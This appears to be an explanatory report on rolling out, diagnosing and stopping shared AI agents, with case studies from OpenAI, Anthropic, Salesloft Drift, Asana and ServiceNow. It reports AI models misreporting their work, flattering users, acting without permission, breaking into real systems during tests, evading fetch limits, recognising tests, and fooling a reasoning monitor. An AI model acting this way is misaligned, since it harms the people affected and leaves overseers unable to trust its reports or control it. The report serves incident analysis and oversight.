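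The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The model praised users too readily, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI monitored the release for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

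A larger trial would probably not have stopped OpenAI from releasing the update, because the A/B test measured whether users approved of the model, and people often approve of flattery. Adding users would have made the same misleading result look more certain. The ratings were also a poor check on the update because they had helped to train it. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should earn more of them in a trial, even if something else has gone wrong. An operator should judge a new version partly by measures that weren't used to train it.

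A trial release could miss an update that grants refunds too easily. Shoppers would be happier, complaints would fall and conversations would end sooner, so an operator who judged the trial by customer satisfaction would see reason to release the faulty version to everyone. The operator could detect the problem by having people review a random sample of refunds without telling them which version granted each one.

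OpenAI expanded the update from a small test to everyone within about a day, which left little time to learn from wider use. The fault took roughly two days of full use to become clear, so pausing for several days at, say, 10% of users might have revealed it while most people still had the old model. This is uncertain because fewer users would also have produced fewer complaints.

OpenAI concluded that problems with a model's behaviour should be able to block a release even if the numbers look good. It promised to give testers' impressions more weight, add tests for flattery and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Later publications suggest that the checks became broader. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes tests for emotional reliance on the model, which were not part of the release process in April 2025. By October 2026, OpenAI had published a safety report, *GPT-6 Sol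 and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), even for an update to existing models.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a faulty model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before any customer received it. The model was due in October, and people expected it to be much better at working without help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Internal testing found that it had become worse in two ways. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

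Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from giving up too easily. The fault was thus closely tied to the improvement OpenAI wanted. An agent that persists when it meets obstacles will complete more tasks, but it may also try to get around rules that block its way.

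An A/B test that measured completed tasks or satisfaction could easily have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra, as the earlier trial had favoured the flattering GPT-4o, because users can't mark down a model for actions they don't see or false reports they believe. This time OpenAI had suitable measures in its report on GPT-6 Astra, published weeks earlier, which covered whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, for example when its search tool is broken.

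The decision is weaker evidence of what testing alone can do, because OpenAI was under unusual pressure. According to NPR, the company had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Without that pressure, the same test results might have led to a release with warnings.

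In November the company released a successor, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its model for the hardest projects. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it does what people intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become less reliable as models get better at spotting them. This makes trials with real customers more important, but also riskier, because customers will find it harder to notice faults if the agent leaves problems out of its reports.

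### What a rollback leaves behind

AWS recommends choosing in advance a version that has proved stable and rolling back to that, rather than to the previous version, which may be only an hour old. Returning to old instructions or permissions should take less than five minutes, and the operator should practise it every quarter. Replacing a model for hundreds of millions of users takes longer, as OpenAI found. Its engineers changed the instructions first, which can reduce the harm while the full rollback is under way.

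After the rollback, someone still has to find the wrong refunds, correct the records and write to the people who received false information. This is much easier if the log records which version carried out each action. The hypothetical operator would have 30,000 tasks to check after the 15-day trial, compared with 200,000 after one day of full release.

The new version may also have written to the agent's memory. Suppose it wrongly noted that a retailer accepts returns without a receipt. After the rollback, the old version will read that note and repeat the mistake. Labelling each memory with the version that wrote it lets the operator review or remove the suspect ones. The operator also has to look for later entries based on them, as with a poisoned memory. If the new version stores its notes in a new format, the old one may not be able to read them. This is worth testing before the trial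 begins.

Customers also adapt to the new version. If it starts to flag duplicate invoices, an accounts team may stop looking for them. After a rollback, neither the agent nor the team checks for duplicates, and duplicate payments may go out for weeks before anyone notices. Long trials make this more likely, which is a reason to prefer a 5% trial for three days over a 1% trial for 15, provided monitoring can detect the faults quickly. At a minimum, the operator should tell customers when it returns them to the old version and list what the agent no longer does.

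Rolling back an update can reopen a security hole if the update included the fix for it. Releasing security fixes separately from other changes avoids this, because the operator can then withdraw a bad change and keep the fix.

### Customers who stay on an old version

Some operators let customers choose when to move to a new version. A bank can then try the new version on its own cases first and avoid an update during its busiest week. If the update is bad, customers who have waited are unaffected, and the operator can compare them with those who updated.

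Fixing a version protects a customer only from changes to the parts it covers. CrowdStrike's customers could delay new code, but not the data file that crashed their computers. Similarly, an agent with a fixed model can behave differently if the operator edits the shared instructions, replaces a tool or adds to a global memory. A fixed version should therefore cover all of these, or the operator should say which parts can still change.

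Waiting also delays fixes. If 200 of the 1,000 customers stay on an old version for 30 days after the operator releases a fix for a prompt injection, they are exposed to it for a total of 144,000 customer-hours. That is 32 times the 4,500 customer-hours from releasing the fix to one cell an hour. The operator also has to test, monitor and support every extra version, and a model provider may eventually withdraw the old model whether or not the customer is ready.

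A reasonable compromise is to let customers delay changes in behaviour for a limited time, but not security fixes. The operator can often make a security fix outside the model, for example by blocking a tool from sending data to unknown addresses, and then apply it to every version. Some security fixes do change how the agent behaves, and customers in regulated fields may need time to check them. For these customers, temporarily switching off the vulnerable tool may be better than waiting or updating without checking.

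### Who should go first?

The operator's own staff are the obvious first users, since they can consent and know how to report a fault. But they don't run shops or hospitals, so customers have to join at some point. Volunteers also consent, and OpenAI's plan for an early phase relies on them, but they are likely to be enthusiasts with more patience and technical skill than most customers. They may therefore work around faults that would stop an ordinary customer.

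Some operators, including Cloudflare, release updates first to customers who pay nothing. Free service is arguably a fair exchange for some extra risk, especially if customers know about the exchange and the worst outcome is a few minutes without service. The argument is much weaker for an agent that could delete a small charity's records, because customers on the cheapest plan may be the least able to recover.

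Rotating the trial group spreads the risk more evenly. If the hypothetical operator releases 26 versions a year and picks a new random 1% of customers each time, each customer has about a 23% chance of being in at least one trial that year, whereas customers in a permanent trial group would be in all 26. The operator can still keep the group varied by drawing at random within each group of similar customers, though a customer who is the only one of its kind would be chosen every time. That customer deserves something in return, such as a discount or a faster response when something goes wrong.

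If a trial leaves out hospitals and other customers for whom errors are dangerous, the new version's first real test with them comes at full release. It is better to include a few of them and have a person approve each action the new version proposes. The trial then measures how often staff reject its proposals, and a bad proposal does no harm if they catch it.

Customers should know when they are in a trial, partly because they can help find faults. If telling them raises the share of faults they notice from 50% to 80%, the hypothetical operator needs about 19 days instead of 30 for a 95% chance of noticing the one-in-10,000 fault. The main objection is that people who know they have a new version may examine it more closely, which makes it look worse than the old one. They may also keep their most important work away from it. The operator can reduce the difference in scrutiny by asking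 customers on the old version to check just as carefully, or by telling both groups that a trial is under way without saying who has which version.

OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later called this an error. It now promises to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. A business that buys a shared agent has an even stronger claim to be told about updates, because it is responsible for what the agent does. The shopper who is wrongly refused a refund never agreed to the trial and may not know that an AI agent made the decision. Operators can't ask every shopper for consent, but they can set aside money to compensate shoppers harmed by a trial and let them reach a person who can reverse the decision.

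## Is the fault in one customer's setup or in the agent itself?

A wrong refund looks the same whether it comes from a customer's badly worded rule, a false lesson in a shared memory or a new model version. To find the cause, the operator has to compare customers who have the problem with those who don't, check which parts of the agent each group shares, and work out the order in which the cases began.

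### What the affected customers share

For each affected customer, the operator lists the model version, the version of the instructions, the tools, the documents the agent searched, the memories it read, the credentials it used and the servers it ran on. A part is suspect if most affected customers have it and most others don't. If the affected customers share no such part, they may have separate local faults.

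The list is only as reliable as the operator's records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds of information that help explain an incident: logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the agent's tools. It recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep this information for investigators. A log of only the agent's replies would not show which refund rule or memory the agent had read.

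Suppose the operator has given a new version to 100 of its 1,000 customers. Wrong refunds have affected 12 of those 100, and 3 of the 900 on the old version. The rates are 12% and 0.33%, a 36-fold difference. If the version made no difference, the chance that 12 or more of the 15 affected customers would be on the new one would be less than one in a billion.

The new version could still be innocent, because something else may differ between the two groups. Perhaps the operator tried it mostly on customers who have a certain refund tool:

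| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with the refund tool | 12 of 60 affected (20%) | 3 of 15 affected (20%) |
| Customers without it | 0 of 40 affected | 0 of 885 affected |

The totals are the same as before, but among customers with the tool, the version makes no difference, so rolling back the model would fix nothing. The operator should repeat the comparison for each important tool and setting before blaming the version.

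Customers who know they have a new version may also look harder for faults. If they report 80% of wrong refunds and other customers report 50%, the true counts would be about 15 of 100 and 6 of 900. The difference would fall from 36-fold to about 23-fold, which is still too large to ignore.

An experiment gives better evidence than a comparison. The operator can rerun an affected customer's task with simulated tools and change one part at a time, first the model version, then the instructions, then the customer's settings. Each combination needs several runs because an agent can act differently each time. If a fault occurs in one run in five, ten runs will show no fault about 11% of the time, and twenty runs about 1%.

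A fault that disappears under standard settings may still be in the shared part of the agent. In the earlier example of the misplaced decimal point, switching the customer from yen to dollars would remove the fault, but so would returning to the old version. The customer's setting is reasonable and the defect is in the shared part, so every other customer who uses yen is at risk.

### The order of the cases

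A local fault usually begins after the customer changes something, such as a rule or a permission, while a common-cause fault begins after the operator changes something. Cross-customer spread has an earliest case, and each later case should be linked to a previous one, for example by a memory entry that one customer's agent wrote and another's read.

A gradual release can make a fault with a common cause look as if it is spreading between cells. If the operator updates one cell an hour from 9 a.m. and the fault takes two hours to appear, the first cell has trouble at 11, the second at noon and the third at 1 p.m. If the operator instead counts the hours since each cell's update, the apparent spread disappears, because every cell has its first case after two hours. A fault that was spreading could also reach cells that had not received the update.

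The order of complaints can mislead too. One retailer may check its refunds every evening and another once a month, so the operator should use the logged time of each wrong action instead of the time of the complaint.

A fault in one version of the agent can sometimes affect customers on another version through shared memory. In the version comparison, the three affected customers on the old version might have unrelated local faults, or their agents might have read false notes that the new version wrote to a global memory. Checking which entries those agents read would show which explanation is correct.

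### How much a second complaint should count

Operators often have to judge before they have 15 cases to compare. Suppose one customer reports a strange refund, and the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that the fault is shared, meaning either spread or a common cause. Within an hour, an unrelated customer reports the same fault. The chance of such a report is 50% if the fault is shared and 1% if it is local. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

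**chance that the fault is shared = (0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 93%**

These inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. The second report raises the probability of a shared fault so much because it is 50 times as likely if the fault is shared. That is true only if the two customers are independent. If they hired the same consultant, who gave both the same faulty refund rule, the chance of a second report might be 25% even if the shared agent has no fault. The second report would then raise the probability of a shared fault only from 20% to 33%. The same problem arises if the second customer looked for wrong refunds after reading about the first customer's case online.

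The 1% also depends on how narrowly the operator defines "the same fault". If complaints about yen refunds that are 100 times too large normally arrive once every 100 hours, 1% is about right. If the category is "wrong refunds" and those complaints normally arrive once every five hours, the chance of a coincidence within an hour is about 18%, and the second report raises the probability of a shared fault to only 41%. A support team that records complaints under broad headings will therefore find it harder to recognise a shared fault.

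Silence from other customers is also evidence, though weaker. If nobody else complains within the hour, the probability that the fault is in the agent falls from 20% to about 11%. It should fall less for a fault that customers rarely notice, because silence is then likely in either case.

An operator that released a new version that morning should probably set the starting figure well above 20%, while one that has changed nothing for a month might start at 2%, in which case the second report raises it to about 51%. How high the figure must be before the operator stops the agent for everyone depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. In the meantime, the operator can check the logs of a few similar customers, which may give better evidence than waiting for a third complaint.

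### Three faults that looked like one

Complaints are harder to interpret if several shared faults overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case in its coding agent, Claude Code. In March and April 2026, users complained that the agent had become worse, and the company eventually traced this to three changes in the harness:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Where it had an effect |
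|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Users who kept the default setting |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality on three models |

Each change reached a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the symptoms users described depended on when they used the agent and which features they relied on. For instance, someone who never left a session idle would not have encountered the second fault.

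The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Because of a bug, the harness deleted it again at every later step, so the agent kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the agent from reusing cached text, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A support team could easily have treated the forgetfulness and the usage limits as unrelated problems.

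This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal tests showed no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in quality. The harm came from this line in combination with other changes to the instructions. The separate changes in the GPT-4o update had also looked harmless until OpenAI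 combined them.

The faults did not affect customers who called the models directly, without this harness. An operator can use a similar comparison to narrow its search. If customers using the same model with a different harness are unaffected, the fault is probably in the harness or something that comes with it.

Users did some of the diagnosis themselves. Stella Laurenzo's published analysis of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls suggested that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing it straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the analysis, though the symptoms closely match the three causes. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible. It has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to run a broad set of tests for each model on every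 change to the instructions.

### Searching old logs for more cases

Once an operator understands one case, it can search its logs for others that nobody has reported. Several AI companies did this in 2026, though they mostly searched records of tests and training, not customers' accounts. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and disclosed this the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search that Anthropic then began on 23 July, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

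In September, Anthropic reported that it had relied on an AI agent to find the records for that search, and that the agent had missed a batch. Staff found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

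It is sensible to check that a search finds the known cases again, but four cases are too few to show that it misses few incidents. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The search might also do better on known cases than on new ones, because engineers may have designed it with the known cases in mind.

OpenAI's review has been slower. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) cites a person briefed on the matter who estimated in mid-September that the company had found about two dozen incidents. The number kept rising as staff went through the logs, and outside researchers found many cases before OpenAI did. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More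 Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

Counts from such reviews are of little use unless readers know how many records the company searched and what it counted. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Some came from tests that deliberately provoked misbehaviour, and most were not known to have caused harm. The total also depends on the number of test runs, which is in the hundreds of thousands or more.

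Sorting the cases by type can make them more useful. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups a later set of cases into four categories, one of which is using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages. That category is specific enough to search for, unlike "misbehaviour".

A business operator could do the same on a smaller scale. The hypothetical operator's agent performs about 6 million tasks in 30 days, and 2% of them, or 120,000, concern refunds. Suppose one refund in 1,000 is wrong, and an automatic grader catches 90% of the wrong ones but also flags 1% of the correct ones. The grader will flag about 1,300 refunds, of which only 108 are wrong. At three minutes each, staff would need about 65 hours to check them all. That is manageable, but it would be a mistake to notify customers based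 on the grader's flags alone.

### When the setup and the model are both at fault

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside company, Irregular. The instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that this is a problem in the supply of tests, not four independent model failures. In July, Anthropic similarly called the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than a model failure.

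By September the company still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now also blamed the models for misreading evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for pursuing their task recklessly. For part of the evidence, researchers edited what the models could see and reran them from points in the original records. Claude Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behaviour when they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

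Anthropic also ran several models through the same simulation of one incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Since the setup was the same, the difference must come from the models. It is less certain that this result holds for real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

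SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by mistake and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test kept it from doing so. The model's recorded reasoning never described its surroundings as a simulation. Closing the internet connection would have prevented this incident as well as the others, but training models to recognise real surroundings might not have.

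Anthropic regrets drawing strong conclusions in July about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them. An operator who asks a shared agent why it issued a mistaken refund should be similarly cautious about the answer, because a plausible explanation that cites the customer's rule does not prove that the rule caused the error.

### A second model may make the same mistake

Giving the task to another model may not settle whether the fault is in the customer's setup or in the agent, because models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

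*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

Both results come from multiple-choice questions, which have few possible wrong answers. An agent can go wrong in many more ways, so identical errors may be rarer. Still, suppose the operator thinks a wrong refund is equally likely to have come from the customer's ambiguous rule or from the agent's model, and a second model then makes the same error. If the second model would do so 90% of the time when the rule is at fault and 20% of the time when the first model is at fault, the chance that the rule is at fault rises from 50% to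 82%. If the models share so many errors that the 20% should be 70%, it rises only to 56%.

A correct refund from the second model, using the same rule and documents, is more informative because it shows that the customer's setup contains enough to do the task correctly. The same caution applies to automatic reviewers. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's recorded reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. A reviewer that sees only the actions and their results can't be misled by the reasoning, though some actions may be harder to interpret without it.

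### Comparing customers without exposing their data

To compare customers, the operator has to read data that is kept separate to protect them from each other. A retailer that bought a separate memory and credential may not expect the operator's staff to read its refund records when a bank complains.

The operator can do much of the comparison without reading customers' records. Version numbers, tool lists and refund times are enough to calculate the 36-fold difference and do most of the work on the order of cases. If the operator needs the content, it can run the grader separately inside each customer's partition and send out only the number of suspect refunds. Counts for small groups can still reveal information about a single customer, for example when only one hospital uses a certain tool. Customers can also search their own logs, as Laurenzo did, and share only what they choose.

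An account that can read every customer's logs could expose all of them if misused, so it should be read-only and expire after the investigation. If the reviewer is an AI, the logs may also contain the prompt injection that caused the fault. Giving the reviewer a new session for each customer, with access only to that customer's logs, keeps a successful injection from affecting other customers.

Some customers insist that the operator keep no records, which protects them from leaks but leaves nothing to search later. The operator must then leave them out of its comparisons instead of counting them as unaffected. If the operator has no logs for 400 of the 900 customers on the old version, and none of those 400 complained, the rate for that version is 3 in 500, and the difference between versions is 20-fold instead of 36-fold. Checking the agent's work as it happens can partly substitute for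 logs. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines keeping no customer data with automatic monitoring for misuse. Such a monitor can look only for faults that someone has already thought of, whereas an operator with logs can search them for a new fault months later.

Removing names from the records can also make it impossible to notify the people affected by an incident. OpenAI trains models partly on consumers' data, though not business customers' data, after removing names and contact details. Seetharaman and colleagues report that this is supposed to make the data difficult to trace to anyone. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Parekh (2026), citing TechCrunch, writes in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* that OpenAI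 could not notify the people affected. A business operator can avoid this problem by replacing each customer's name with a code and storing the list that matches codes to names separately, with two members of staff required to agree before anyone opens it.

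## How have operators stopped shared agents in practice?

Companies have stopped AI agents in ways that range from blocking a single action to withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people. In the best-documented cases, they stopped the agent within about a day of deciding to, but the fault had gone unnoticed for much longer. Often someone other than the operator was best able to stop the agent, such as the model's supplier or a company whose systems the agent connected to.

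### From one request to the whole service

The table below lists stops from narrowest to widest. An agent instance is one running copy of the agent, which may handle several sessions. The speeds are rough estimates, measured from the decision to stop.

| What stops | Who can usually stop it | How fast | Half-finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Operator or model supplier, through an automatic check | Before the action runs | The blocked step never happens, but earlier steps stand |
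| One session | Customer or operator | Seconds | That task ends partway |
| One agent instance | Operator, or a customer with its own instance | Seconds | Every task on that instance ends partway |
| One customer | Operator, or the customer by cancelling the agent's credentials | Seconds to minutes | All of that customer's tasks end partway |
| One tool for everyone | Operator or the connected platform | Minutes | Tasks fail when they reach the tool, and others continue |
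| One version | Operator for the harness, model supplier for the model | Minutes for instructions, hours or more for a model | Tasks fail or continue on another version |
| The whole service | Operator, or the supplier of its model or servers | Minutes to hours | Every task ends partway |

Anthropic uses the narrowest kind of stop in its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check for models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a check can prevent harm instead of cutting it short, but only for behaviour its designers thought of. For example, a check that holds every refund above $500 would miss hundreds of wrong $20 refunds.

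Some companies now sell controls that can stop agents at several levels. In 2026, MuleSoft, a software company that Salesforce owns, released one called Agent Kill Switch. MuleSoft says it can stop a single request, a session, an agent instance or an entire tenant. A stopped instance can't get around the block through another connection to the model, and other agents refuse its requests. The product also keeps a tamper-evident record of who stopped what, and when.

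If an operator buys the product to manage its own agents, the operator may be the tenant, and a tenant-wide stop would cut off all of its customers. To stop the agent for only one customer, the operator would need a separate instance for each customer or some other way to tell their sessions apart.

MuleSoft says that a single command restores the agent to the exact state it was in before the stop. It argues that this makes people more willing to stop the agent on a suspicion, because they can undo a mistaken stop in seconds. That is a good argument for easy restarts, but restoring the agent does not reverse what it has already done in other systems. Restoring the exact state could also bring back the problem. If the agent's conversation or memory contains a prompt injection, someone has to remove it before restarting the agent.

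MuleSoft advises companies to decide in advance what a "soft stop" and a "hard stop" mean for each important agent. MuleSoft's own hard stop cuts off traffic immediately. A soft stop could let current tasks finish while refusing new ones. For example, if an agent records a return and then refunds the shopper, a hard stop between those two steps leaves the shopper without the money.

The hypothetical operator's agent starts about 8,300 tasks an hour. If each takes six minutes, about 830 are under way at any moment, and staff would have to check all of them after a hard stop for every customer. A soft stop would let them finish. If one task in 1,000 goes wrong, that would add less than one harmful action on average, so a soft stop is clearly better. But it is a poor choice if an attacker controls the agent, because six more minutes may be enough to copy a customer's records.

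### Banning an attacker's accounts

The most familiar way to stop a shared agent from serving one customer is to ban that customer's account. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected an espionage campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

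Banning the attackers' accounts made sense because the danger came from what those users wanted to do. Switching off Claude Code for everyone would have stopped a lot of legitimate work. But one attacker can hold several accounts, so the operator has to find them all, and a banned attacker may return under another name. The attackers had also convinced Claude that it was doing defensive security testing, a trick that could have worked from other accounts, so Anthropic also improved its detection of such misuse.

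Choosing what to shut off is harder when an attacker has taken over a real customer's account. Banning the account would end the attack but also stop the customer's own work. Cancelling the stolen login and closing its open sessions would end the attack with less disruption to the customer, provided the attacker has not created other logins.

### The Drift thefts

Drift is an AI agent that chats with visitors on companies' websites and passes possible buyers to sales staff. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens for its customers' other systems, such as their Salesforce databases. A token is a digital key that lets one program act in another without a password. In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from many of these customers.

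The thieves used the agent's tokens from their own programs, so they did not need to trick the agent into doing anything. The Record reports that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, then got into Drift's AWS account and took the tokens.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from Salesforce databases to between 8 August and at least 18 August. The thieves searched the copied data for passwords and for keys to services such as AWS. The companies involved then widened their response in stages:

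| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google | Cancelled the tokens of Drift's email tool, disabled Drift's link to Google Workspace and warned customers about every token Drift held |
| 28 August | Salesforce | Disabled every connection to Salesloft's products |
| 2 September | Salesloft | Announced that it would take Drift offline |

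The first stop covered every customer but only one of the systems that Drift connected to. On 9 August, the thieves had used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft still indicated on 26 August that customers who did not use Salesforce were unaffected. Google's investigators confirmed the email access on 28 August.

By then it was clear that the thieves had also taken tokens for hundreds of online services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI (Krebs on Security, 2025). Unless customers cancelled these tokens themselves, many could have remained valid for at least eight days after the first stop.

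The first estimate of scope seems to have been based on the evidence of misuse, which came from Salesforce. It would have been safer to assume that the thieves had taken everything stored where Drift kept its tokens. This is easier to see in hindsight. When Salesloft announced that it would take Drift offline, investigators had not yet publicly established how the thieves got in.

Salesloft's first alert also made the problem look smaller. According to Krebs on Security, the company asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would replace their tokens, but did not suggest that anyone had stolen the old ones. A customer could easily have taken this for routine maintenance and seen no reason to search its Salesforce records for exposed passwords, which still worked after the tokens stopped working. Larsen and colleagues advised affected organisations to find and replace such passwords.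 The thieves had deleted some traces of their searches, but the logs survived, so customers could still check what had happened.

Taking Drift offline would not have ended the thefts by itself, because a stolen token works whether or not the chat agent is running. The platforms that accepted the tokens could stop the thefts more effectively by blocking the connection. Martin (2025) reports in *Salesforce Disables All Integrations With Salesloft* that Salesforce blocked all of Salesloft's products until further notice, including those with no known part in the thefts. According to SQ Magazine, Salesforce later restored the other connections but left Drift's off. Customers could also cancel Drift's access to their own systems without waiting for anyone else.

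The shutdown was mainly meant to let Salesloft review and strengthen Drift. In the meantime, the chat agent disappeared from customers' websites. The Hacker News (2025) cites Google's estimate that the thefts may have affected more than 700 organisations. It names more than two dozen that had confirmed they were affected, including Cloudflare and several other security companies. Salesloft claims more than 5,000 customers, but not all of them use Drift, so these figures do not show what share of Drift's customers were affected.

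### Asana switched off one connector

On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes software for organising teams' work, launched a connector that let a customer's AI agent look up and use the customer's Asana data. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to other software. On 4 June, Asana found a bug that could show one organisation's data to connector users at another.

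According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), the exposed data could include task details, comments and uploaded files, but only within the limits of each user's permissions. Asana contacted the roughly 1,000 customers it estimated were affected. UpGuard (2025) notes that the incident involved no outside attack.

Asana switched off the connector for everyone. Lyons dates the shutdown from 5 to 17 June, while UpGuard's account suggests that it began on the day Asana found the bug. The fault was in a shared component that was meant, among other things, to keep customers apart, so cutting off one customer would have left the others exposed. Asana did not have to close its whole product because the fault was in the connector, so people could still use Asana directly while their agents lost access to it for nearly two weeks.

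A faster shutdown would have done very little to limit Asana's data exposure. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* concludes that the connector had been leaking for a month. If the bug was there from the launch, it went unnoticed for 34 days, and the shutdown took a day at most. Cutting that day to five minutes would have reduced the exposure by about 3%, compared with about 20% for finding the bug a week earlier.

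An agent that used the connector may also have kept what it read. If it had saved another company's task list in its memory or in a report, switching off the connector would not have removed the copy. Customers therefore had to check both whether others had seen their data and whether their own agents had stored someone else's.

### ServiceNow repaired its agents without a shutdown

ServiceNow kept its service running while it updated the software to fix the impersonation flaw described earlier. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) records that ServiceNow reserved an entry for the flaw in the public catalogue of software flaws on 28 October 2025. The company updated most of the copies it hosts two days later and published the entry on 12 January 2026, 74 days after the update. PointGuard AI's *ServiceNow “BodySnatcher” AI Platform Vulnerability (CVE-2025-12420)* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3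 out of 10.

Repairing the flaw instead of shutting the agents down let customers keep using them, and the quiet update did not alert attackers who had not yet found the flaw. ServiceNow could do this because it had no evidence that anyone was exploiting the flaw, and GCVE, another catalogue of flaws, also lists no exploitation. If an attack had been under way, even the two days between the catalogue entry and the update could have been too long to leave the agents running.

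ServiceNow did not control every copy, however. The catalogue entry advised customers who had not yet updated to do so promptly. Publication put those customers at greater risk until they updated, because attackers could now read about the flaw. A supplier can reduce this risk by warning such customers privately before publication, or by letting them switch off the vulnerable agents until they can update.

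### A government order withdrew one model from everyone

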